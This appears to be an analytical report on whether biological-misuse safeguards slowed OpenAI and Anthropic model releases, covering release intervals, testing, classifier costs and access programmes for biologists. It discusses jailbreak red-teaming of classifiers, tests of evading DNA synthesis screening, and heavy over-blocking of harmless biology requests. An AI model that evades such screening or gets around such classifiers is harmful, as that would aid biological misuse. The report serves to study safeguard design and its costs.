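The intervals between releases shortened slightly, whereas they should have grown if safeguard work had accumulated. The first three after GPT-5 averaged 70 days and the last four averaged 64. The 75 days before GPT-6.2 Astra would have been two shorter intervals if OpenAI had not shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn for reasons unrelated to biology. SecureBio still described GPT-6.2 Astra as OpenAI's latest flagship on 2 December 2026, but only 15 days had passed since its release, so that unfinished interval gives no sign of a slowdown.

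These figures leave out the Codex models, which are versions for writing software, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which are cheaper and less capable than Astra. OpenAI released several Codex models between its general flagships. Adding either group shortens the typical interval.

| Releases counted after GPT-5 | Number of intervals | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main flagships only | 7 | 75 | 97 |
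| Main flagships and GPT-5.3-Codex | 8 | 56 | 97 |
| Main flagships and the four Codex models | 11 | 49 | 77 |
| Main flagships, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 8 | 56 | 97 |
| Main flagships, Codex models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 12 | 44 | 77 |
| Every model in the table from GPT-5 on | 14 | 27.5 | 77 |

GPT-5.3-Codex is the strongest candidate to count as an additional flagship, because OpenAI released it in the 84 days between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and its version number falls between theirs. Counting it splits that interval into 56 and 28 days. GPT-6 Sol is a weaker candidate because OpenAI released it 19 days after Astra to offer much of Astra's quality at a lower price.

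The bottom row counts side releases and the 108-day figure for the period before GPT-5 does not, so the two are not comparable. OpenAI had side releases in the earlier period too. It launched the small reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January 2025, GPT-4.5 on 27 February and GPT-4.1 on 14 April. On 16 May it released codex-1, a version of o3 for programming. Including those four lowers the earlier median to 38 days, compared with 27.5 days for the later period, and chance could easily produce a gap of about ten days.

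### Two model series before GPT-5

Until August 2025, OpenAI had two series of top models. The GPT series answered quickly and served most ChatGPT users, while the o series took longer but did better on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming. GPT-5 combined the two. OpenAI lists gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

How long customers had waited for GPT-5 depends on which earlier model we count from. It came 113 days after o3, 161 days after GPT-4.5 and 451 days after GPT-4o. Counting from o3 would suggest little delay when High treatment was introduced, while counting from GPT-4o would suggest a huge one, even though OpenAI had released several better models in the meantime.

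The choice of series also changes the baseline:

| Models counted before GPT-5 | Intervals | Median |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, o1, o3 | 84, 132 | 108 |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, o3 | 122, 84, 132 | 122 |
| GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 | 122, 84, 84, 48 | 84 |

The second and third rows follow the rule of starting in 2024, because GPT-4o came out on 13 May of that year. They differ only in whether they include GPT-4.5, which was OpenAI's largest GPT model at the time but was not a reasoning model and did worse than o1 on many difficult problems. OpenAI's flagships came much faster after GPT-5 if GPT-4.5 is left out, but the pace shows almost no change if it is included. All three baselines are at least as long as the 75 days that followed.

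The merger also complicates the comparison, whichever baseline is used. A company that combines two series can put more people and computing power into the one that remains. Its releases might come faster even if High treatment added weeks of work to each.

### Counting only new generations

The best case for a hidden slowdown comes from the o series. OpenAI took 216 days to go from o1-preview to o3 and another 113 to reach GPT-5. Its next model with a new leading number, GPT-6 Astra, came 392 days later, though OpenAI released five upgraded main flagships in between, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The pace fell sharply under High treatment if o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-6 are counted as successive generations.

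The sequence from GPT-4 to GPT-6 suggests the opposite. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 followed 877 days later, but the wait for GPT-6 was less than half as long. Both sequences have some basis in OpenAI's naming, but each includes at most one interval after the safeguards began.

OpenAI uses the word "generation" for more than changes in a model's leading number. When it announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT in December 2026, it said it generally retires models "two generations back" (TechRadar, *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*, 2026). GPT-5.6 is two generations behind GPT-6.2 only if GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 count as separate generations. By that definition, many of the releases between GPT-5 and GPT-6 were also new generations, and the 392-day gap mostly disappears.

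The pace of OpenAI's upgrades is another reason to doubt that High treatment caused the gap. OpenAI applied the safeguards to these upgrades too, so a heavy burden should have slowed them, yet they came out every couple of months. High treatment could still have delayed GPT-6 alone, since a much stronger model might need far more biological testing than an upgrade. But OpenAI's stated concern before that launch was cybersecurity, and it announced in *Path to Astra* that it had found the model to be at the Critical level in that area.

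### Starting the clock in July or August

OpenAI first applied High treatment to ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. The flagship counts exclude ChatGPT agent because it is a product rather than a numbered model. The first flagship under High treatment was GPT-5, released on 7 August.

Counting ChatGPT agent as a release splits the 113 days between o3 and GPT-5 into intervals of 92 and 21 days. OpenAI was preparing its first High safeguards during the 92-day interval, which was shorter than the 108 days typical of the earlier period. The 21-day interval falls under High treatment and lowers the later period's median from 75 to 65.5 days.

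If ChatGPT agent does not count as a flagship, moving the start of High treatment to 17 July makes little difference, because OpenAI released no other flagship in those three weeks. The change only affects which period the 113-day gap belongs to. Most of that gap had passed by 17 July, so assigning it to the High period favors finding a slowdown. Even so, the median gap in that period rises by one day, to 76.

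The July launch narrows down when preparing safeguards for the first time could have delayed GPT-5. By then OpenAI had biological safeguards that it was willing to use with the public, but it had used them only in ChatGPT. GPT-5 was due to go into the API on its first day, so some preparation for the API may have continued into August.

### Access in stages

If some customers get a model later than others, the launch date doesn't show the full delay. Biological safeguards would be most likely to delay the API release. OpenAI can ban a suspicious ChatGPT user, but its API customer is often a software company, and the person asking about viruses may be one of that company's users, whom OpenAI can't easily identify. OpenAI might reasonably have released a model in ChatGPT while it finished the protections for the API.

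High treatment may have slowed the release of GPT-5.5, but only very slightly. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April 2026 and updated it the next day with information about safeguards for the API, which suggests that API customers waited one day. OpenAI did not give biology as the reason in its note about the update. Before the launch, it had commissioned targeted attacks on the model in both biology and cybersecurity, so concerns about either could have contributed to the delay, or neither.

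Among these flagships, o1 had the longest known API delay, 12 days in December 2024, before High treatment began. GPT-5 reached ChatGPT and the API together. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 also became available in ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and the API on the same day. We would not expect this pattern if biological safeguards had regularly delayed API access.

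GPT-5.6 had a different kind of staged release. OpenAI first gave it to selected partners in a limited preview and said it would keep testing and coordinating with them before releasing it more widely. The 77 days between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol include this preview and are also the longest interval once Codex models are included. OpenAI treated the models as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but the first finding it highlighted was their improved cybersecurity ability, and it did not single out biology as the reason for the preview.

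OpenAI also released its newest models to different groups of ChatGPT users at different times. GPT-6 began to reach everyone on 7 October, 34 days after Astra's first release, in an update that OpenAI presented as faster and more visual. GPT-6.2 Sol came to the ordinary Chat tab about a week after it launched in the Work and Codex modes. TechRadar reports that OpenAI described the Chat version as tuned for everyday conversation and better at protecting teenagers. Neither explanation involves biology. The main new restriction on GPT-6.2 concerned cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), and it limited what customers could ask for and did not affect when they got the model.

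Work on GPT-6.2's biological safeguards continued until shortly before launch. SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated configurations on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio had found that an early variant with the outer classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so the fault was in a second line of defence.

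All the GPT-6.2 variants SecureBio tested used the same underlying model, so that model existed at least 22 days before its public release. For GPT-5, the equivalent figure was 25 days, if the date on SecureBio's test version is reliable. Both figures are minimums, but their similarity is consistent with a roughly constant release lag as OpenAI kept launching new flagships. SecureBio's testing took up 18 of the 22 days before GPT-6.2's release. OpenAI also had to assess the model's cybersecurity and self-improvement abilities before launch, and we can't determine from SecureBio's dates which of these assessments finished last.

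## What did each new launch have to do again?

A developer's second launch under a set of safeguards should take less work than its first, because the company can reuse much of what it has already built. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic could reuse its classifiers and the protection for its model weights, but it still had to find out what the new model could do and whether the existing safeguards worked with it. If biological safeguards delayed releases, the delay should have been longest at the first launch and shorter afterwards, until a model needed a new kind of protection.

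| Part of the work | Before the first launch | At later launches |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Build the controls, hire the staff | Keep them running, audit them |
| Threat models | Work out with experts how an attacker might use a model | Check whether anything has changed |
| Classifiers | Design them, generate training data, attack them | Retrain them, test them with the new model |
| Enforcement | Set up monitoring, bounties and customer vetting | Keep them running |
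| Capability tests | Write the tests and run them | Run some or all of them again |
| Outside testing | Find testers and give them the model | Give them the new model |
| System card | Write it | Write a new one or an addendum |

### What Anthropic built before Opus 4

Anthropic started working on ASL-3 safeguards before it had a model that required them. It decided to protect its next top model with them after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the decision came at most 87 days before it released Opus 4.

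The whole preparation took much longer, though Anthropic gives no start date. In July 2023, it discussed requiring a second person to approve access to model weights. It ran an early bug bounty in 2024, and its researchers published a paper on the classifiers in January 2025. For that paper, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that made the guarded model answer most of the questions in roughly as much detail as an unguarded model would.

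Anthropic could do much of this work before Opus 4 was finished. The classifiers are separate models, so it could develop them using older Claude models. It ran a pre-launch bounty with the ASL-3 classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used answers from the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare new classifiers with old ones. Work done while a model is still training does not add to its release lag. Only the final checks have to wait, because they test the near-final model and its classifiers together.

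The security work carries over even more easily, because a control that protects one model's weights can also protect the next model's. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic expected 5 to 10% of employees to work on security, and by May 2025 it had 5.2% in security and related roles. Outside auditors had reviewed the early design and suggested important improvements. Companies that host Claude also had to have equivalent controls. Anthropic doesn't have to repeat any of this for an upgrade, but it does have to keep paying the staff and auditing the controls.

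OpenAI's first launches followed a similar pattern. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for GPT-5 built on more than a year of work on biology and chemistry, and many of them were similar to those it had put on ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier. By the following spring, most of the new safeguard work was outside biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes an approach similar to that for earlier models in the series, except that GPT-5.4 was the first general-purpose model to get protections for High capability in cybersecurity. Those protections built on work for GPT-5.3-Codex.

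The biological safeguards spread to more models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (5 May 2026) introduced the first of its Instant models, the quick-answering versions, to be treated as High in biology. Extending a working system to another model is presumably much easier than building it, although a model with far more users could put more strain on the human reviewers.

### Updating the classifiers

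Retraining a classifier can take less than an hour. Anthropic tested retraining on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks on its classifiers, split into an older and a newer half. It had language models write variations on the older attacks, trained a classifier on them and then tried the newer attacks. The share of newer attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, though deploying it could take days.

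These figures are for patching a known kind of weakness. Both halves of the test came from the same red-teaming exercise, so the newer attacks probably resembled the older ones. Anthropic found that the method helps less against unfamiliar types of attack. The retrained classifier also blocked more harmless biology questions. A new model might need broader changes, especially if it can do dangerous things that the old classifiers were not built to detect.

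The tests that Anthropic ran on its classifiers just before launching Opus 4 show what it would have to check again. The classifiers blocked:

- 64.6% of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, called WMDP
- 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed virus experiments
- all of the material from an internal trial on planning a biological attack
- 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions

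Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the first two tests, because both leave out the most dangerous material. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of attacks that had worked against an early version, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. All of these tests are automated, so repeating them for another model should depend more on computing time than on recruiting people.

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes the checks required before the company releases a model with significantly different capabilities or an existing model in a new kind of product. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, has to consider whether the threat model has changed, whether the classifiers still cover the right topics and whether good jailbreaks have become public. Anthropic also promised to reassess the whole argument for its safeguards at least once a year. At the typical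 pace of launches since Opus 4, a full review at every launch would have meant one about every 55 days.

### When a model needs a full assessment

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment only when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), published with Opus 4.1, gives two ways to meet that criterion. The first is a gain on automated tests in the risky domains equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. The second is six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

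Opus 4.1, released 75 days after Opus 4, met neither condition, so the policy required no new testing for biological weapons. Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, to track progress and check its assumptions. It also shortened its set of misuse tests, ran them only in English, and took a "lightweight" look at the model's behaviour. thezvi pointed out in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement* that the whole system card and testing process was optional.

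The six-month condition stops a company from avoiding assessment forever by shipping small upgrades. But when new flagships come out 55 days apart, three can launch within six months and all rely on one assessment, provided none is a big jump in capability. This probably helps explain why upgrades could come so quickly under ASL-3. Being able to reuse an assessment also gives a developer a reason to prefer upgrades over new generations, though Anthropic would have commercial reasons to do so anyway.

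Anthropic didn't use the exemption as fully as it could have. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not notably more capable either, but the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* still has a full chapter of biology tests. thezvi's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* quotes Anthropic as saying that the testing informed its decision to release the model under ASL-3. Until then, only the Opus 4 family had used the ASL-3 classifiers.

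Anthropic changed the rule in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic now puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall judgment of risk. It publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. When a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic has to discuss how that model affects the previous report.

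This made Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected users in April 2026, a useful reference point. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.8 could help with chemical and biological weapons and concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Mythos Preview. It used nearly the same words about Claude Sonnet 5 a month later and made a similar comparison for Sonnet 5.5. A company that keeps a stronger model in limited release can do its most demanding assessment on that model without making ordinary customers wait for the result. The company then has less to prove before it puts weaker models on general sale.

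Anthropic published no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance the frontier. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, disputes this shortcut. It argues that Opus 4.8 could inherit the risk profile of Mythos Preview only if it were no more capable than Mythos Preview on any relevant measure, and it did better on two of the biology tests. One tested evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders, and the other tested predicting properties of RNA. Anthropic gave reasons for discounting both results.

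The critic is right that a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at the one step that holds an attacker back, and evading DNA screening could be such a step. But Anthropic did run the biology tests on Opus 4.8, and the critic's two results come from those tests. Anthropic skipped only a new company-wide risk analysis, and it released Opus 4.8 with the same CB-1 protections as the models before it.

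### Biology tests from one launch to the next

Anthropic's biology testing was already broad at its first ASL-3 launch. Anthropic reported ten kinds of evaluation for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from multiple-choice questions to human trials. Most later system cards covered fewer, though the Opus 4.5 card also covered ten.

| Card | Biology tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Ten kinds, including trials with human participants and expert red-teaming |
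| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | Automated tests, all voluntary |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Six kinds |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Automated tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Ten kinds, including a human trial and red-teaming with a US government body |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Five internal tests, plus SecureBio's |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | No results reported |
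| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Full safety suite, with targeted red-teaming in biology |

The human trials are the hardest part to repeat. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet.

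According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic recruited eight to ten participants per group through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. The institute found no such trial at the six other companies it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Groups this small can detect only a large effect, and participants who can write a plan may not be able to carry it out. Still, a trial like this gives more direct evidence than any quiz of whether a beginner could get useful help. It also requires new participants and graders each time.

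Sonnet 4.5's tests omitted the trial. Anthropic lists six tests: long virology tasks, virology questions with images, evading DNA screening, part of LAB-Bench (a set of laboratory questions), creative biology, and short computational tasks. The list also lacks the expert red-teaming and weapons-knowledge questions from the Claude 4 card. A later card, apparently the one for Opus 4.5, has the same six and adds four: bioinformatics tests, a virology trial with human participants, expert red-teaming, and red-teaming with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last three were aimed at ASL-4.

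After the first launch, the amount of testing dropped for the upgrade and the cheaper models, then rose again for the next big Opus release. That release still came 56 days after Sonnet 4.5, almost exactly the usual interval. Either Anthropic could run the extra tests alongside its other work, or it started them early enough to avoid a delay.

OpenAI published many more numbers for GPT-5 than for GPT-5.1. SecureBio's tests of gpt-5-thinking, as OpenAI reported them, put it close to the older o3 and well above human experts:

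| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | not given |

OpenAI's five internal tests gave less consistent results. On 108 questions about fixing published laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, every model beat 63%, the 80th percentile score for PhD experts, but none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI also wrote a new test from 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves, and gpt-5-thinking beat o3 on it by one percentage point. From these results, a reasonable person could argue either way about whether the model was dangerous to give to a beginner.

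Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covered biology in one sentence, which said that OpenAI was continuing to treat the model as High and apply the corresponding safeguards. It gave no biology scores. OpenAI did evaluate near-final versions for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where it had not treated GPT-5 as High, and concluded that they had no plausible chance of reaching High. Judging by what it published, OpenAI needed new evaluations only in the areas that did not already have safeguards.

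GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, the shortest interval between OpenAI's flagship releases in this period. The programming version followed a week later, and its system card, *GPT-5.2-Codex*, again focused on cybersecurity. OpenAI found the model very capable in that area but still below the High capability level.

This lighter treatment did not become permanent. In April 2026, OpenAI put GPT-5.5 through its full suite of safety tests, commissioned new red-teaming in biology and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It saved some work by treating most of the results as valid for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model using more computing power per question. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-5's Pro version in 2025, but tested that version separately on biology because the model was so close to the High threshold.

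### What a precautionary designation leaves to prove

A developer that wants to release a strong model without heightened safeguards has to show that the model doesn't need them. Anthropic did this for Haiku 4.5, which is why the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* includes a set of ASL-3 tests. Anthropic didn't have to show this for Opus 4 because it applied ASL-3 as a precaution.

Being allowed to launch a model before determining its status can save a lot of time, because, as Anthropic wrote in May 2025, "as models approach our thresholds of concern, it takes longer to determine their status". Opus 4's status was still undetermined at launch. If Anthropic's policy had required an answer first, the company would have had to release Opus 4 later or decide on weaker evidence.

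The case for applying safeguards, rather than proving a model safe without them, gets stronger with each launch. Anthropic had to build the safeguards for Opus 4, but mostly just had to leave them on for Opus 4.1. Proving that Opus 4.1 was safe without them would have been at least as hard as it was for Opus 4. Once the safeguards exist, a company in a hurry therefore has good reason to keep designating its models as dangerous. The main drawbacks are the expense of running the classifiers and the legitimate user questions they block.

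A precautionary designation removes the need to determine whether a model has reached one threshold, but it leaves open the harder question of whether the model has reached the next. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to rule out the need for ASL-4 before it released any model under ASL-3. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is Critical, though its short addendum on GPT-5.1 doesn't mention that threshold.

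Automated tests are becoming less useful for judging whether a model can guide someone through making a virus. A low score on virology questions is good evidence that it can't, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can, since knowing the answers is only part of the work. According to Anthropic, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on the Virology Capabilities Test to scoring comfortably above them within a year. Once a model outscores the experts, the test no longer helps rule out the risk, and the developer has to use slower methods such as human trials.

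Laboratory studies would be slower still. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024, with eight people doing basic biology procedures, and found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the result was weak evidence about the model and cast some doubt on how much of a barrier practical skill is. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A study like that can inform many launches, but running one before each launch would be hard.

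In May 2026 Anthropic redefined CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, around whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, another critique on LessWrong, calls this a weakening of the policy because it treats a shortage of such specialists as the only obstacle worth measuring. A model might help a well-funded team in other ways without crossing the threshold. Anthropic's definition is easier to apply, since it compares the model with a particular kind of expert. The higher bar also makes future launches less likely to have to wait for new safeguards.

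### How long outside testers had

The published dates suggest that outside testers usually get two or three weeks with a new model. METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own, spent three weeks on gpt-5-thinking. SecureBio tested a version of the model with refusals removed, which is labelled 26 July. If that is a date, it was 12 days before the launch. This version matters most for biology, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 in 2026, so the time for outside testing had not shrunk, even though OpenAI had been through the process many times by then.

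Other testing of GPT-5 ran for about as long. OpenAI reports that two groups spent two weeks on attacks that hide instructions in outside content, and that Microsoft's red team spent several weeks testing successive versions for many risks, including help with weapons. More than 400 outside testers put in over 5,000 hours. That averages about 12 hours each, so the total reflects the number of testers more than the time each one had. Teams can work at the same time, so the weeks of testing don't add up to a delay of the same length.

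METR's main complaint was that it got access too late. It said that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to address it would already have passed, because the risks it was studying also arise when OpenAI uses the model internally or when someone steals the weights. Delaying the public launch by another month would not have fixed this. METR wanted such assessments to happen before or during training, or to leave enough margin to cover further development.

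OpenAI published the criticism in its own system card. It had also given METR all the key background information METR asked for, which METR said made it much more confident in its conclusions than in previous pre-release evaluations. METR thought those conclusions would probably still hold after a further improvement no bigger than the one from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

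## What did the safeguards restrict, if not the release date?

The biological safeguards mainly restricted what people could ask Anthropic's strongest models. Most customers barely noticed the restrictions, but biologists were affected much more, and some waited months for full use of a model that other customers already had. The safeguards also used computing power, though Anthropic found ways to make them use much less.

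### What the classifiers cost to run

According to Anthropic's January 2025 paper on its classifiers, an early version withstood the testers' attacks but needed too much computing for everyday use and refused too many harmless requests. The paper also describes a later version that increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. The classifiers that Anthropic launched with Claude Opus 4 were smaller, so they probably needed less computing.

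A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) described a design that needs less computing. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing. The system also uses probes, which look for signs of danger in calculations the main model is already making and so need little extra computing. The whole system used a fortieth of the computing needed to run one large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 screens for cybersecurity misuse in a similar way, with a probe checking every request and a second model judging those the probe flags.

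Anthropic's announcements of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 include no figure for the computing used by these models' classifiers, which cover far more of biology. Prices still fell. Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $50 per million output tokens, less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Many other things affect prices, so the drop shows only that the classifiers were not expensive enough to push prices up.

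Business customers also gave up some privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. Some companies previously had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their data. From September 2026, eligible customers could return to such an agreement while Anthropic prepared a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure. The retention rule was meant to catch all kinds of misuse, so biology accounts for only part of this burden.

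### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic relaxes the safeguards for Mythos customers in the area where they work.

When a classifier flags a request to Fable, the system passes it to a weaker Opus model, originally Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing. It also notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

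Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow biological-weapons block on its earlier models was enough, partly because it worried about well-funded attackers and partly because its models could now do more real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of AAV, a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models without being explicitly trained for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it routed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

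Anthropic reported that fallbacks of all kinds occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. They were unevenly distributed. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%.

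The gap of almost 38 points consists of questions that Fable 5 declined and Opus 4.8 then got right, so a student using the fallback would have lost very little. Researchers probably lost more. In a blind comparison of molecular biology hypotheses, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time.

The launch brought an immediate backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, describes the over-blocking as a running joke and reports that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions mid-task. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic,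 partly because of these interventions. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to loosen the block quickly.

### Loosening the block

The first improvement was to the fallback, the model that answers biology requests blocked on Fable 5. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5, released in July, was less dangerous in biology than Fable 5, so it did not apply the same broad block. Opus 5 then replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

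In August, Anthropic narrowed the block itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately made the original block too wide. The classifier had a safety margin between clearly harmless and dual-use requests, where it blocked questions that were very likely innocent. To shrink the margin, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules on what to allow, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on the new rules and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

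In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could ask Fable 5 about symptoms, lab results and school-level biology with far fewer interruptions, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

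Fable 5.1 kept the August classifier, and the 85% figure in its launch announcement is the cut that classifier had already made, measured against the original Fable 5. Biology blocks fell by about another 40% from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security.

| Date | System | Requests blocked | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
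| January 2025 | Research classifiers | 0.38 points more refusals on ordinary traffic | 23.7% added |
| January 2026 | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | 0.05% of ordinary traffic | a fortieth of one large classifier's |
| June 2026 | Fable 5 at launch | fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, all subjects | – |
| August 2026 | Fable 5, updated | about 85% fewer biology fallbacks than at launch | – |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 | – |

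Together, the last two cuts would leave 9 biology blocks for every 100 there were at the launch of Fable 5. This figure is rough because Anthropic may have measured the two cuts on different traffic. If the November figure comes from live use, some of the drop could also be due to biologists who had given up asking.

The table's rows are hard to compare because the first two count refusals on ordinary traffic, the third counts sessions, and the last two are relative changes with no starting rate. None of the figures for Fable gives the share of blocked requests that were harmless, which a biologist would most want to know. The closest is OpenAI's figure of about a third for its 2025 monitor, but that came from deliberately difficult examples.

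### Full access for vetted biologists

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it expected to admit some biomedical researchers "in the coming weeks" to a programme without the biology restrictions. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described launching such a programme as one of the company's highest priorities and recommended Opus 5 in the meantime. On 1 September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company had developed with the US government.

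That was 84 days after Fable 5's release. For professional biologists, then, the safeguards did cause something like a release delay, though it doesn't show up in launch dates. Part of the wait was due to the US export-control directive, because nobody could use Fable 5 for some of that time. Biologists outside the first group waited longer. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to certain US organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more, including some abroad. By November, life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

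The wait mattered because the models had become useful in the laboratory. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that would bind to 12 targets, a common early step in developing a drug, and had two outside organisations test the designs. Nearly half worked, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. By November, Mythos's advantage over cheaper models had narrowed. On Anthropic's protein-design benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. The verification programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models, so some biologists may be able to use a cheaper model once Anthropic relaxes its restrictions for them.

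OpenAI announced its equivalent, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, a year earlier in the GPT-5 system card. The program offers less restricted models to vetted customers working in areas such as biodefence. For each account, OpenAI reviews the proposed project and the customer's biosecurity credentials and internal controls. The models still refuse to help make weapons but otherwise assist with dual-use biology.

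### A student and a virologist

Suppose a student asks Fable 5.2 why changing the shell of the virus AAV can make a gene therapy work better or worse, and a virologist asks it which of 200 altered AAV shells will assemble properly.

The student's question is close to the boundary because it is about modifying a virus, but it is general and educational. In June, Fable 5 would probably have sent it to Opus 4.8. After two rounds of loosening, the classifier most likely lets it through and Fable 5.2 answers. If the classifier does flag the question, Opus 5 answers instead, which should be good enough for a question like this.

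The virologist is asking for molecular design on a virus, so the classifier almost certainly flags her request and Opus 5 answers instead. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, but they are narrower and a gene-therapy question is unlikely to trigger them. She gets real help, though from a model that Anthropic considers weaker in biology. Mentioning her job wouldn't help much, because an attacker could claim the same job.

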